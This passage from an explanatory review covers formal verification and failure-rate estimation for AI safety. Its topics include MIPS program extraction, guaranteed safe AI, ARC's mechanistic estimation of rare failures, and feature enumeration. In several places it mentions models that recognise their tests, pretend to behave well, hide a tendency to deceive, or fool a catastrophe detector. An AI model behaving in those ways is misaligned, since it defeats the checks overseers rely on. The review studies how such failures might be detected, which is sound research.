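MIPS then simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, because we can rotate or stretch the hidden state and adjust the weights to compensate. MIPS chooses coordinates in which the parts of the hidden state interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the simplified program stores those numbers and adds them, whereas the program produced without this step updates five variables using constants such as 190, 480 and −187.

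The third step is to find a discrete code in the hidden states. In the network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters. These clusters store two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In other networks, the states lie on a grid, and MIPS works out which whole numbers the points represent. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each state is 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

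After this, f and g are just tables that turn bits into bits or whole numbers into whole numbers. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop. For binary addition, with digits a and b and carry c, it finds

digit = a XOR b XOR c
new carry = 1 if a + b + c > 1, and 0 otherwise

where the first line gives 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts on the right. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the last carry becomes a 1 in front. The answer is 100, which is 4.

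Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, to prove that this program adds any binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. The network, which they had trained on examples, could still get an untested sum wrong. The proof also took manual work, which they hope to automate.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS solved 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. A task counts as solved only if the Python program is 100% accurate. The results show a clear pattern across eight groups of tasks that cover most of the benchmark.

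| Kind of task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Repeating a current or earlier number, or adding up numbers | 13 of 13 |
| AND, OR, XOR and NOT | 4 of 4 |
| Simulating a moving object | 3 of 4 |
| Deciding whether a count is odd or even | 4 of 6 |
| Adding two numbers written in base 2 to base 7 | 1 of 6 (base 2) |
| Keeping a running total modulo 3 to modulo 8 | 1 of 6 (modulo 3) |
| Dividing a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | 0 of 3 |
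| Finding the most common number so far | 0 of 3 |

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states are almost discrete but too noisy, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no simple formula fits. A person looking at such a table can often guess the rule, but MIPS can't. In other cases, including finding the most common number, the network stores information in continuous quantities, so there is no discrete code to find. They think both problems are probably fixable, the first by training on a smaller range of numbers and the second by adding floating-point variables to the programs.

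The score of 32 out of 62 overstates how well the overall approach works, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. All the tasks are also easy for a programmer. Parts of the method would be hard to scale up, too. For example, the number of ways to label the clusters grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, which these recurrent networks do not have. This is a step towards extending the method to transformers, but a program that explains attention is still far from one that could replace a whole language model.

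### Programs written by language models

Michaud and colleagues also gave the benchmark to GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30 tasks. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, but failed on 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved. The comparison favored MIPS, which could train on as many examples as it needed, while GPT-4 Turbo saw one list of ten inputs and the ten matching outputs, and had three attempts. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model in January 2024 but is far weaker than current models, so those 13 tasks are poor evidence that extraction can still solve problems that language models can't.

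When people can specify a task exactly, language models that write code and prove it correct could make it unnecessary to extract a program from a network, since a proof is equally valid wherever the program came from. For instance, we can specify sorting by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. If a language model can write a sorting program and prove that it meets this specification, there is no reason to train a network to sort and then extract a program from it.

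Extraction would still be useful if a network had learned something that neither people nor language models could write down. Michaud and colleagues point out that MIPS does not depend on human code, so it might find new algorithms. But the adding program uses a method people already knew, and an unfamiliar algorithm in a large network would probably be much harder to extract.

### World models and guaranteed safe AI

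A proof about a program's outputs may not cover their consequences. The property "never sends more than £10,000" concerns only the output, but "never injures anyone" depends on what happens after the program acts, so proving it requires a description of the world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model predicts each output's effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

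Interpretability is optional in this framework if the verifier checks every output before it takes effect. For example, an untrusted model could propose a schedule for a power grid, and operators would use it only if it came with a valid proof that no line would overload.

Dalrymple and colleagues still see several uses for interpretability. It could help turn a network into verifiable code, as in MIPS. It might also let engineers break a model into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. Some specifications depend on interpretability directly. For example, no one could verify that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful without a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

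They discuss a direct alternative to their own approach, in which researchers extract an understandable policy from a network and prove things about it without a separate world model. They suspect this may be harder, because a policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. A good chess strategy, for example, is longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. They accept that only experience will show which approach is easier in a given field.

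A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system whose proof covers n steps meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest deploying systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup ready to take over.

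The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main public programme in this area, *Safeguarded AI*. An early programme page lists a budget of £59 million. One part of the programme was to build a shared language for world models, specifications and proofs. Another was to develop the machine learning, and a DevelopmentAid listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), shows £18 million for a single team to lead its second phase.

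ARIA cancelled that competition before choosing a team. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models had improved so quickly that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In May 2026, ARIA updated the programme's thesis to focus on tools and cybersecurity. It is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme has therefore moved towards systems whose specifications people can write down, and none of this work requires understanding a large network's weights.

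### Harm is hard to specify

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

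Proving that an AI system causes no harm would require world models far more detailed than any now available. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order and must never produce a harmful sequence. To predict what a new virus does to a person, he argues, we would need to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. We would also need measurements of a real body to start from, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

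Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to define harm. A chatbot could mislead people without producing anything false, for example by showing a genuine photograph out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Developers could instead use something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

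Finally, someone has to check that the machine in use matches the one described in the proof. Its wiring may differ from the design or contain a secret back door, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine. Dickson concludes that physical guarantees would require continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

The defenders' most convincing reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Checking a DNA order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This guarantee is achievable because it doesn't cover new pathogens that are missing from the list. But they also propose an AI system that would verify whether any given sequence's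 risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection to that seems right for the foreseeable future.

Another reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. The model can also be deliberately vague, listing everything a person might do rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier can then prove that the system is safe in every case. This resembles pessimal ablation and has a similar drawback. If the list is long enough to be realistic, the verifier may reject nearly every useful action.

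Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems minor compared with the other problems because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. They also concede that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

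Tegmark and Omohundro hope that better AI will make all this easier. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proving theorems, but sees little evidence that it will help enough with modelling the world, a problem on which experts have already spent millions of hours. The change in ARIA's programme is consistent with both views, since ARIA expects rapid progress in AI and is applying it to software first.

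### Knowledge that does not fit in a short program

Even with a clear specification and a good world model, developers would still need a verifiable program with the network's abilities, and it is not obvious that one exists.

A program for binary addition fits in two lines because one rule covers every case. But no rule gives the capital of every country, so a program that outputs the capitals has to contain a list of them. Few tables can be replaced by a much shorter program. There are 2ⁿ possible tables of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by such a program. Real knowledge is more regular than a random table. Most English plurals end in "s", for example, but a program still has to list the exceptions.

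A long program can be easy to verify. Suppose a program looks up a drug in a table of 10,000 doses and caps the result. We can prove that its output never exceeds the cap as easily as we can prove the limit on the valve setting, without reading the table. But to prove that the program never recommends a harmful dose, we would have to check every entry against medical evidence.

A program extracted from a language model might similarly consist of a little code and an enormous store of data, with proofs that cover only the code. This would work best if the model kept its knowledge separate from the algorithms that use it, but it may not. In the Mary and John task, which seems to be about grammar, the circuit matched GPT-2 small especially poorly when the sentence mentioned a kiss or a necklace.

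Other abilities may have a short program but not a fast one. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. A network that plays well evaluates positions without searching that far, and someone would have to extract its method of evaluation. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss in performance, which would require a program that is simple enough to verify, fast enough to run and as skilful as the network. MIPS found such programs for small tasks with simple rules, which is weak evidence about abilities such as writing prose or recognising a face.

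If no such program exists for most of what people want from AI, developers who insist on one will fall behind those who don't. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it can't compete with generally capable AI as a replacement. One compromise is to keep the network for the tasks that need its knowledge and verify the system around it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where engineers can specify safety for the whole vehicle even though nobody can define exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian. But if the car's safety depends on the network noticing pedestrians, the engineers still need evidence about how often it misses them.

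## Estimating the chance of failure without a proof

If a car's network misses one pedestrian in a hundred, its engineers can discover this by testing. To show by testing that it misses no more than one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion tests without a miss. They may also never find a proof that it stays within that limit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop a third method, which would estimate the failure rate from the network's weights.

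An estimate without a proof can be wrong, but it avoids the main weakness of compact proofs, which have to assume that small unexplained errors all push in the same direction. Errors with no pattern usually cancel out, and an estimate can account for this.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' informal rule of treating two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

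Suppose a payment system sends money to the wrong person only if three checks all fail, and each check fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three happen together on

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

of inputs, or one in a billion. A test on 100,000 random inputs would measure each of the three rates to within about 10%, but would have only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a joint failure.

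The estimate is badly wrong if the checks fail for the same reason. If all three fail whenever the amount contains a comma, the true rate is one in 1,000, a million times the estimate. Testing would soon expose that, but probably not a weaker connection that made all three fail together once in 10 million inputs. The estimate would then still be too low by a factor of 100. A proof that used only the three separate rates would have to allow for the worst case, one in 1,000.

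Butler and Finelli warned against this same assumption in redundant software. ARC's answer is that independence is only a starting point, and the estimate must change when someone points out a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

where each x is a random bit. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets, and the whole expression is true whenever all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. An explanation that mentions the shared x₂ corrects the estimate.

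Christiano and colleagues use the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that people find valid without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it could predict that its estimates for some kind of quantity were too low, it should already have raised them.

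ARC now calls these estimates mechanistic, though it says it has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs, out of about a million possible ones. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return about 0.0001, because it would use 1 for the 100 tested inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest.

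ARC expects that there would be a reason for a network to return 1 on all 100 inputs, and it wants the estimator to use that reason and not the pattern. This looks perverse, since the obvious conclusion from the pattern is that the network always returns 1, but a model that recognised its tests could produce the same 100 outputs.

### Measuring surprise

ARC has a way to measure how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-1,024 event has 10 bits. The total is

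surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If we expected each output to be 1 half the time, the surprise is 1,024 bits. Then someone notices that the last gate outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1, and that its second input is always the opposite of its first, so the output has to be 1. If the second input could have come from any of 1,000 places in the circuit, the wiring is a one-in-1,000 coincidence. The explanation therefore takes about 10 bits and leaves no surprise.

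A designer who tried 1,000 random circuits and kept the best one could easily have found a coincidence of that size. ARC therefore considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies this to a recurrent network with ten weights that reads two numbers and says which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 times. The network uses ReLUs, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each one the network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. ARC's explanation has three costs:

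- the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four of them is larger than 1 in size (14 bits)
- which multiple is larger in each of four regions (4 bits)
- the fact that the two multiples agree to within one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions (22 bits)

The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly what training needed to select these weights. The explanation also gives the error rate. The network is wrong only in two thin slices of the plane where the multiples don't quite match, and these make up about 1/13,000 of the plane. Measuring that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

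### No coincidences

This approach can work on every network only if every surprising behaviour has an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a term from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC acknowledges that counterexamples could be an obstacle.

ARC's Eric Neyman formulated a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Take a random reversible circuit C, one that never turns two different inputs into the same output, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so we would expect about 2ⁿ exceptions to P. When n is 10, that is 1,024 exceptions, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has none, there ought to be a reason.

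The conjecture is that there is a fast program V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

- for every circuit C with property P, some advice makes V accept C
- for at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

P has the same form as a safety property, since it holds when no input of one kind leads to an output of another kind. If NP ≠ coNP, some true statements of this form have no short proof. The conjecture requires less than a proof, because V may also accept up to 1% of random circuits, nearly all of which lack P. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with P has a short reason for it that a program can check, even when there is no short proof.

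### Matching random sampling

Surprise accounting is a demanding standard, and ARC now concentrates on a more practical one. The matching sampling principle compares an estimator with the ordinary method of running the model on N random inputs and averaging the results. It says that for every model architecture M there is an estimator G with the following property. For every setting of the weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every N

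1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the model N times
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, N) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

The second condition is that G's average squared error is no larger than the error from estimating with N random samples. Here x is a random input, and c is a random context that changes the question about the model for each estimate. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

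ARC's argument for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits. By a simple argument, its average output should be 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs. A mechanistic estimator must find the cause. Different parts of the circuit might share inputs, as in the example with x₂, and the explanation can then include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That could easily be chance, since 49% is only about 10 combinations fewer than half. In this case, the explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations itself.

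To be useful, an explanation must also be possible to find. In a second version of the principle, an "explaining" algorithm observes training and builds up π as the weights change, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, producing a model with an explanation would take twice as much computing time as producing the model alone.

An estimator that only matches sampling would not help with rare failures, though. If a failure has probability p, the second condition allows a typical error of about √(p/N). If p is one in a billion and N is a million, the allowed error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 30 times p, so an estimator that always returned 0 would meet the condition. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The method's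 value for safety depends on this expectation being correct.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways to estimate small probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on prompts drawn from a simple distribution. There were eight such distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python, and each token in a prompt was chosen independently. For each model and distribution, they used up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

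Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a prompt 10,000 times more likely, that prompt counts for 1/10,000 as much. The first method adjusts the distribution at each token position separately, while the second moves from one prompt to another by changing one token at a time.

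The other two methods don't need to find a prompt that produces the rare output. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), applies the presumption of independence by splitting the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treating them as independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

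Wu and Hilton score each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, while one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
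| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All the methods beat a constant guess, but none is accurate. The best result for the four-layer model, 1.48, is about as bad as overestimating every probability elevenfold. QLD does worse than importance sampling at every model size. It improves with many more samples, but levels off before matching importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the two parts are not independent enough.

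Importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, so it can't do much more than a good attacker could, a limitation that doesn't show up in these tests. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that uses SHA-256 to scramble its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code. Methods like QLD could in principle estimate the probability of failures that no search would find.

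The experiments also cover only single-token outputs and prompts with independent tokens. A developer worried about one token could block it, but the failures that matter would involve long outputs or a series of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new loss function and a method that breaks a rare event into stages. If one prompt in ten reaches a first score, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for eight stages, the final event has probability one in 100 million. The stages don't have to be independent, because each rate is measured among the prompts that passed the previous stage. But the method still has to find examples of the rare event, a limitation Wu and Hilton point out in an earlier method of this kind.

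### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-layer perceptrons with independent random weights. Each input coordinate is drawn from a standard Gaussian (bell curve). The task is to estimate the network's average output over these inputs for a particular set of weights.

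The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the network's activity from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs of this kind, and let the network compute

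ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

Each inner ReLU has an average output of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The total inside the outer ReLU therefore has an average of −0.20 and a variance of 0.68. If we treat this total as Gaussian, the outer ReLU's average output is 0.238. The true value is 0.256, so the estimate is within about 7%, and we made it without running the network on any input. The error arises because the total's distribution is skewed, and the estimate leaves out the third cumulant, which measures skew. In a wide layer, each unit adds up hundreds of terms, and such a sum is usually much closer to Gaussian.

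The full algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. It updates them with an exact formula at each matrix multiplication and uses a polynomial approximation at each ReLU. Cumulants that involve the same unit more than once need special treatment, because they don't shrink as the network gets wider. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number from the next order. Without these adjustments, the mean squared error would not fall as the width n grows, but with them it falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

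| | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | about ε² | proportional to n²/ε² |
| Best version of cumulant propagation | about ε² | proportional to n/ε² |

The second row is a theorem that the algorithm is n times faster than sampling for wide networks. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe they could extend it. The theorem also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. It bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

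In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised for the hardware.

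The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would almost always miss an event that rare. It beat the other methods they tried down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. This is direct evidence that a calculation from the weights can estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling, at least in a network with no learned structure.

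### Thirty-two weights and 432

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. AlgZoo is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network with ten weights belongs to this family.

The next network ARC analysed has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than it was for the smaller one.

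The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden units. It is trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands part of it. One unit approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others store the largest number with some other position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is still 9 if we leave out the 3 or the 7, but if we leave out the 9, it is 7, which is the second-largest in the full list.

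ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 hidden units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 units to it. ARC's approximate descriptions of five of those 16 units leave errors that nobody has accounted for, and most of the other 11 have denser connections that ARC has not worked out. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if an estimate merely matched sampling on the trained network.

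The number of weights alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to understand. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for transformers with about 8,300 weights. Those bounds would fail ARC's test because even a handful of random inputs would usually give a more accurate estimate, but sampling can't give a proof. ARC therefore has not shown whether these transformers are harder or easier to understand than its own smaller model.

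### Training against the estimate

In June 2026, ARC published an overview of its plan, written from one researcher's point of view. ARC would observe a model's training to detect structure as it forms, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator would then calculate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe on a given distribution of inputs, and training would adjust the weights to reduce that probability. *Competing with sampling* describes the last step as a contest:

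- adjust the input distribution D to increase E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D
- adjust the model M to decrease it.

Here C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other.

Ordinary training can reduce only the failures that appear in its samples, and a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs may never appear. An estimate calculated from the weights could still show that the failure is possible and which changes to the weights would make it less likely.

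Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried a harmless version of this. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only a calculated estimate of the difference between them. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network became less random as it learned.

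Training against an estimate also makes the estimate's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose an estimator is accurate for 999 models in 1,000 but wrongly assigns zero risk to the other one. A search for the model with the lowest estimated risk will tend to find the misjudged model. The same problem arises when developers penalise a model whenever their tools detect deception. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, which requires more than matching sampling on average.

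Other parts of the plan are even less developed. The detector has to recognise catastrophes, and a more capable model might fool it. ARC hoped to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. According to the June overview, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside. ARC has also spent little time deciding what its models should be aligned to.

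### What a low estimate would rule out

Suppose the plan worked and gave a correct failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ for some distribution. If no input were more than a million times as likely in use as under that distribution, the failure rate in use would be at most 10⁻¹². A million tests without a failure gave no useful bound under the same change. A very low estimate would therefore protect against much larger changes in the distribution of inputs than testing can.

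A low estimated chance of failure would not protect against an attacker who already has the right input. For example, a model might misbehave when it reads a factor of RSA-2048. A random number of the right length is one of the two factors with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸. An estimator could output that figure correctly, but someone who knew the factors could still make the model fail every time.

ARC responds by letting D include distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "prompts that contain a factor of RSA-2048". The estimator would then have to determine that the model fails on nearly all such prompts without seeing one. This is Christiano's proposal for pseudo-inputs with an estimated probability of failure added, and it depends on a person or a search finding the right description.

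Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. In principle, this could turn an estimate into a guarantee on all inputs. If all 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens are equally likely, a single bad one makes the failure rate 10⁻⁹⁴, so a proof that the rate is lower would rule out every bad prompt. But an estimate would need an error smaller than 10⁻⁹⁴, which a presumption of independence can't provide. Achieving that precision would require solving the verification problem that estimation was meant to avoid.

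The definition of catastrophe would also have to be very strict. Given so many strange prompts, a harmless model would sometimes produce something bad by accident, and these accidents could hide a small probability of deliberate misbehaviour.

### Objections from inside and outside ARC

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. ARC recommends his critique to its readers. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) argues that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a network just has to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An estimator must be able to accept such facts without explaining them. But then it might also accept "this model behaves well when asked to" as a plain fact, which could hide that the model is only pretending to behave well.

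In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher says that facts about the world, such as names, can go unexplained, but anything that follows from calculation alone needs an explanation. That includes the value of a queen in chess, which ARC had previously been willing to treat as a plain fact. The method should also prefer simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

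This answer is much clearer, but it requires ARC to explain every calculation a trained network has learned to do. An ARC researcher accepts in the reply that the plan now looks more ambitious. Another conceded that any realistic use of the method will have to deal with facts learned from data, because any model worth worrying about will have been trained on such facts.

Matolcsi also asks how a limited explanation can cover what matters. Ordinary training can ignore whatever doesn't affect performance, but the explanation must include a hidden tendency to deceive even if it doesn't affect performance. ARC replies that it no longer plans to choose what to explain. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer any typical question about the network, with the estimator's own computation filling in unimportant details. This resolves the objection if such explanations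 exist, but ARC is far from producing one, as the network with 432 weights shows.

A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* suggested that ARC pursue a less ambitious programme of helping other interpretability researchers check the assumptions they make when analysing a model. This might well be useful even if the larger plan fails, and it would bring ARC closer to the rest of the field, which mostly looks for explanations that people can understand. ARC expects its own explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as incomprehensible, since only an algorithm has to read them.

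The biggest open problem is extending the method from random networks to trained ones. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because low-order cumulants are almost all it needs to track. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be a method that updates the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

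ARC has another reason to observe training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient inspection would reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a calculation in this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would reveal it, but a record of how the structure formed during training might.

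Estimation remains an unsolved problem even for random networks. ARC has launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for them. The first round uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's methods had begun to do worse than sampling. Contestants may use any method, including sampling.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director to concentrate on this plan. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation, but that finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The lack of a result on trained networks is only weak evidence against the plan, since Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work on this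 approach full-time. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano expects a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

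## What interpretability can certify in large language models

Unlike ARC, many interpretability researchers work on commercial language models. They have not produced a guarantee that covers all inputs for any of these models, but they have an argument for how an explanation might eventually support one.

### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the idea that if researchers could list every feature a model uses, they could go through the list and argue that certain behaviours never occur. Even a list of a billion features would be far shorter than a list of every possible prompt.

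A model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception somehow, so searching the list for a feature labelled "deception" and finding none would not be enough. The 2022 proposal therefore suggests a subtler claim about connections, for example that no feature representing deception takes part in certain circuits. The circuits that matter for safety would be the ones that determine what the model tells its users.

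If each neuron represented one feature, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. But models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition. For example, a model can store three features in two dimensions as arrows 120° apart. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and a₃, a measurement along the first arrow gives

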